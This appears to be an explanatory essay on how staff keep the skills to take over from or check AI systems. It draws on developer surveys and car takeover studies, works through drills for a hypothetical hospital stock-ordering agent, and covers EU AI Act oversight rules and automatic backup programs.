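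Most of the evidence on programmers concerns what they believe about their skills. In a survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of respondents reported significant learning benefits from AI and another 32% reported some. In the study's interviews, three of 20 developers said they had at first handed unfamiliar tasks straight to AI but later decided to learn about such tasks first. One account included concerns about losing the ability to solve problems independently.

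*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, describes an unfinished experiment in which programming students felt more confident when AI helped them but less confident that they could apply the skills later without it. Neither study tested working programmers after taking the AI away. Programmers' opinions of their own skill are weak evidence either way, as are the army reservists' predictions about their own retraining.

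Staff turnover can remove a skill from an organisation even if no individual forgets anything. If 20% of a department leaves each year at random and the newcomers learn only the AI system, the share who have ever done the job by hand after five years is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The other two thirds need a full course before a refresher can help them.

### Taking control of a car

Some automated cars let drivers look away but require them to take over when a warning sounds. Researchers usually study these takeovers in a simulator. A volunteer reads or plays a game while the car drives itself, until a warning sounds for something ahead that the car cannot handle. The researchers measure how soon the volunteer steers or brakes, and whether the manoeuvre is safe.

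A driver taking over from an automated system has to work out where the other cars are and what caused the warning. This is harder than getting their hands back on the wheel, and people can start steering before they have done it. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 167 metres in five seconds.

These driving experiments are good evidence about attention but weak evidence about skill decay. The volunteers have usually gone only minutes or hours without controlling the car, and most of them drive themselves in daily life. To measure decay, researchers would have to spend several years following people who hardly ever drive by hand, and compare them with people who still do so regularly. The experiments show that even people with a well-practised skill need time to understand the situation before using that skill.

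### A hospital that loses its ordering agent

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) orders all the stock. It checks the shelves and the surgery schedule, then places about 400 orders a day. One morning at 9:00, it stops working. Thirty of the remaining orders are urgent, and suppliers must receive them by 10:00 to deliver the same day.

Two staff can place orders by hand, and each order takes three minutes, so the 30 urgent orders take them 45 minutes. The table shows how long each stage takes in an unannounced drill, and again after the hospital has fixed the problems it found.

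| Stage | What staff have to do | First drill | Second drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Realise that the agent has stopped | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Authority | Find someone who may declare a switch to manual ordering | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Access | Log in to suppliers' sites and find the list of urgent items | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Steps | Place the 30 urgent orders | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
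| **Total** | | **82 minutes** | **57 minutes** |

In the first drill, staff place every order correctly but miss the deadline. The hospital then makes three changes that help more than extra practice at ordering would. It installs a separate monitor that raises an alarm when the agent stops, lets the shift supervisor declare the switch to manual ordering, and saves an hourly list of urgent items somewhere that does not depend on the agent.

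The three-minute margin is still thin. If one of the two people is away, the ordering alone takes 90 minutes. The hospital should therefore train more staff or find a way to place several orders at once.

A drill also has to test returning control to the agent, which is easy to forget once the urgent orders have gone out. If staff did not record their orders where the agent can read them, it will detect low stock when it restarts and order the same items again. Staff should enter their manual orders before restarting the agent, then check the orders it proposes for a while before letting it send any. Someone must also have the authority to decide that it is safe to restart.

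None of this tests whether staff would notice an agent that keeps running but makes bad choices. Suppose it confuses boxes with single items and orders 40 syringes instead of 40 boxes. The hospital could test for this by planting 20 wrong orders among the real ones over a month and blocking the planted ones from reaching suppliers. If the reviewers catch 12, their success rate is 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The planted mistakes should vary, or reviewers will learn to look only for unit errors.

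### When an update makes the last drill obsolete

An emergency drill can go out of date when the agent changes, so someone who remembers it perfectly may still look in the wrong place. An update may move the list of urgent items, change the stop control, add suppliers or let the agent make decisions it used to refer to staff.

Suppose the hospital drills once a year, and an update changes something that matters to the fallback once in six months on average. If these updates and the failures both come at random, the chance that at least one such update has arrived since the last drill is:

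1 − (1 − e^(−12/6)) / (12/6) ≈ 57%

The procedure that staff had practised would therefore be out of date in more than half of all failures. Drilling every six months would lower this to 37%, but the procedure could still change the day after a drill.

It makes more sense to hold some of the practice after updates. After each update, a member of staff could check whether the log-ins, data, units, stop control or limits on the agent's authority have changed. If only the stop control has moved, a five-minute exercise on that step may be enough. If the new version handles shortages differently, reviewers need to practise with new planted errors, because their success at catching the old version's errors may not carry over.

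### How far pilots and CPR are a guide

The research on pilots and resuscitation applies fairly well to doing the work by hand. Staff responsible for ordering who never place an order lack practice, just as teachers who never give CPR do. The findings on surprise should also apply.

The comparison is weaker for judging an AI's choices. Cardiac arrest calls for much the same chest compressions whoever the patient is, and aircraft engines fail in a limited number of ways that instructors can reproduce. An AI agent can make a mistake that nobody has seen before and present it in the same format as its correct answers, so practising a fixed response helps little. Reviewers need to know the subject well enough to tell when a choice makes no sense, and they maintain that knowledge by making some decisions themselves before they see what the agent proposes.

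Another difference is that a software company can alter an AI system overnight, whereas the recommended way to compress a chest does not change from month to month. Airlines have also learned from decades of accident reports which failures to practise, but a hospital with a new AI agent has no such record.

Other differences favour the hospital. Its staff have an hour rather than a few seconds, so they can use a checklist for most of the steps. The hospital can also run drills safely and with little disruption, because the agent can keep working out its orders in the background and the hospital can send those if staff fall behind.

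AI can also coach people. A second system could invent a different failure for each drill, or talk a new employee through manual ordering, much as ChatCPR gives instructions to bystanders. But if the coach runs on the same model or the same company's servers as the agent, the two may fail together. Staff should do at least some drills without the coach and keep a paper copy of the steps.

### What EU law requires of overseers

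The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but those rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and set these dates:

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as some used in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |

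Systems already in use before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and ignore or reverse its decisions. Overseers must also be able to stop the system in a safe state and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

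These duties suit judging an AI system's work better than taking it over. Neither article explicitly requires overseers to practise doing the work by hand, or sets an interval for retesting them. A regulator could argue that "necessary competence" includes manual skill, but the US rules for nuclear operators leave much less to interpretation because they require an operating test every year. A stop button is also only part of a fallback. Stopping an agent that orders stock prevents bad orders, but someone still has to order what the shelves need.

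Article 26 gives organisations an indirect reason to prepare. They must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk covered by the Act, and a hospital that cannot work without the system will struggle to comply.

These rules probably wouldn't cover the invented hospital's agent. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, doesn't include stock ordering in its examples of high-risk uses. Under the amended Act, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it is used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as efficiency or convenience. The agent might count as a safety component if its failure could leave the hospital without blood or anaesthetics. Even then, safety components are generally high-risk only in settings such as regulated products or critical infrastructure.

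Organisations such as the hospital must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", however the agent is classified. Since the July amendment, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Organisations also have little technical guidance on how to comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the planned European standards for high-risk AI had appeared by then, and it dealt with quality management. A hospital that wants to test the staff who oversee its AI systems will therefore have to design the test itself.

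### Should the fallback be automatic?

The hospital could avoid most of the takeover problem with a simple program without AI. If the agent stops, the program orders a fixed quantity of any item whose stock falls below a set minimum. Staff would not have to remember the steps or a password at 3 a.m., and technicians could test the program every week. Its orders would match the hospital's needs less closely than the agent's, but buying a few too many gloves for a day does little harm.

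The case against a simple backup program is that it can handle only the failures its designers expected. If the stock figures are wrong, it will use them just as the agent did. It will not start if the agent keeps running but makes bad choices. Its minimum stock levels will go out of date as the hospital's needs change. Staff may not notice for days that the agent has stopped, and they will have even less reason to practise manual ordering.

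An invented example illustrates how much these objections matter. Suppose the agent stops twice a year and makes a dangerous ordering mistake once every five years. Staff fail to restore ordering in time in 30% of stoppages, compared with 2% for the program. Reviewers catch 60% of dangerous mistakes, and the program catches none.

| Arrangement | Failures a year from stoppages | Failures a year from bad orders | Total |
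|---|---|---|---|
| Staff take over and review orders | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Program takes over, nobody reviews orders | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Program takes over, staff review orders | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

With these figures, the hospital does best if the program handles stoppages and staff handle judgement. It then has a failure about once in eight years, compared with once every year and a half if staff handle both. The result could change if reviewers lose their judgement because they no longer order anything by hand. But if their success rate halved to 30%, the total would rise only to 0.18 failures a year, still below the figure for the program alone.

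The program would also give staff more time. If it can keep the hospital supplied for a day, staff don't have to take over within an hour and can first read the instructions, call a supplier or find someone who remembers the procedure. They should still practise, because the program's fixed rules would not be enough for a long outage.

A simple backup program suits stock ordering because a crude response is safe for a while. It is harder to justify for work that no simple program can do tolerably, such as diagnosing a patient. The organisation then has to pay people to do the work often enough to stay good at it, or limit what it hands to the AI.
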